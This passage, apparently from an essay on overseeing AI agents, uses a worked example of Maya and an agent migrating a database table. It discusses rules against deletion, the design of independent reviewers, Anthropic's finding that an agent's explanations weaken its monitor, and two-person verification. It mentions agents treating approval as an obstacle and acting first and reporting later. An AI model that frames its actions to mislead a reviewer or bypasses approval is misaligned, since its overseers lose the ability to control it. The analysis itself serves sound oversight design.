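| Maya never mentions Friday | The agent may find out by asking about her plans | The terms may leave it out | The agent asks only if it sees that deletion could defeat her purpose | A general rule against deletion protects the table |
| The new table is forty rows short | The agent tells her, and they revise the plan | The agent tells her, and they agree any change to the terms | The agent may recover the rows and report it afterwards | The agent stops if somebody made a mismatch a reason to stop |
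| On Wednesday, Maya orders the agent to delete the old copy | The agent asks whether her plan for Friday has changed | The order is a proposal to change the terms, unless they let her decide alone | The agent points out the risk, then obeys | The rule holds until the person responsible for it changes it |

Control works best when Maya forgets about Friday, because a rule against deletion protects her even if neither she nor the agent knows why it is needed. It is least effective against problems nobody has foreseen. Without a rule about missing rows, the agent could switch the application to an incomplete table without breaking any instructions. An agent that understood the table's purpose would have a reason to stop.

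The order on Wednesday reveals a disagreement about authority. If Maya is the director, her order should be enough. If her employer set the rule, the lock may apply to her too, which would protect the table from a decision she makes when tired but would also block a good one. Treating orders to stop differently from orders to go ahead could reduce the conflict. An order to stop should take effect at once under any of the designs, while an order to destroy something can usually wait until the person who set the rule has been consulted.

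### Close to the overseer, distant from the agent

The hardest conflict is between involving Maya closely and keeping oversight independent. Pre-commitment, joint planning and explicit terms all involve her more in the work, which helps the agent learn what she needs. They may also make her more attached to the plan, which is a reason to have someone else check the work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for using a second agent as the reviewer. The agent doing the task is under pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the step should go ahead.

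Anthropic's experiments with its check suggest that a reviewer can consider what the user wants without relying on the agent's explanations. The check was worse at catching agents that had gone too far when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The check missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on showing it the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations.

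This arrangement is almost the reverse of the one in Bratman's theory, where partners need to know each other's plans. It suits a reviewer, but it wouldn't suit Maya, who has to hear the agent's reasons to answer its questions and improve its plan. The two jobs require different information, which is another reason not to give both to the same person. However, the evidence comes from software reviewers, and humans may be better or worse at discounting a persuasive explanation. A software reviewer may also be less independent than it looks, because it could have the same blind spots as the agent if the same company trained both.

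An independent reviewer still knows only what Maya has written down. Planning closely with the agent at the start therefore also helps the reviewer, because it produces a record of what Maya wants.

Organisations can also test whether a reviewer is doing the job, which an approval rate can't measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and seeing whether the overseer catches them. But planted errors take up attention too, so in Turan's model each one would slightly weaken the review of everything after it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving oversight.

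Article 14 offers a useful precedent for the most serious decisions. Before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second person who has seen the first one's approval may simply go along with it. Maya could apply the same rule to the one step she can't undo. On Friday, she and a colleague would each compare the new table with the old one, without seeing the other's result. Each check would take one request, and if the colleague found forty missing rows that Maya had overlooked, they could still restore them from the old copy.
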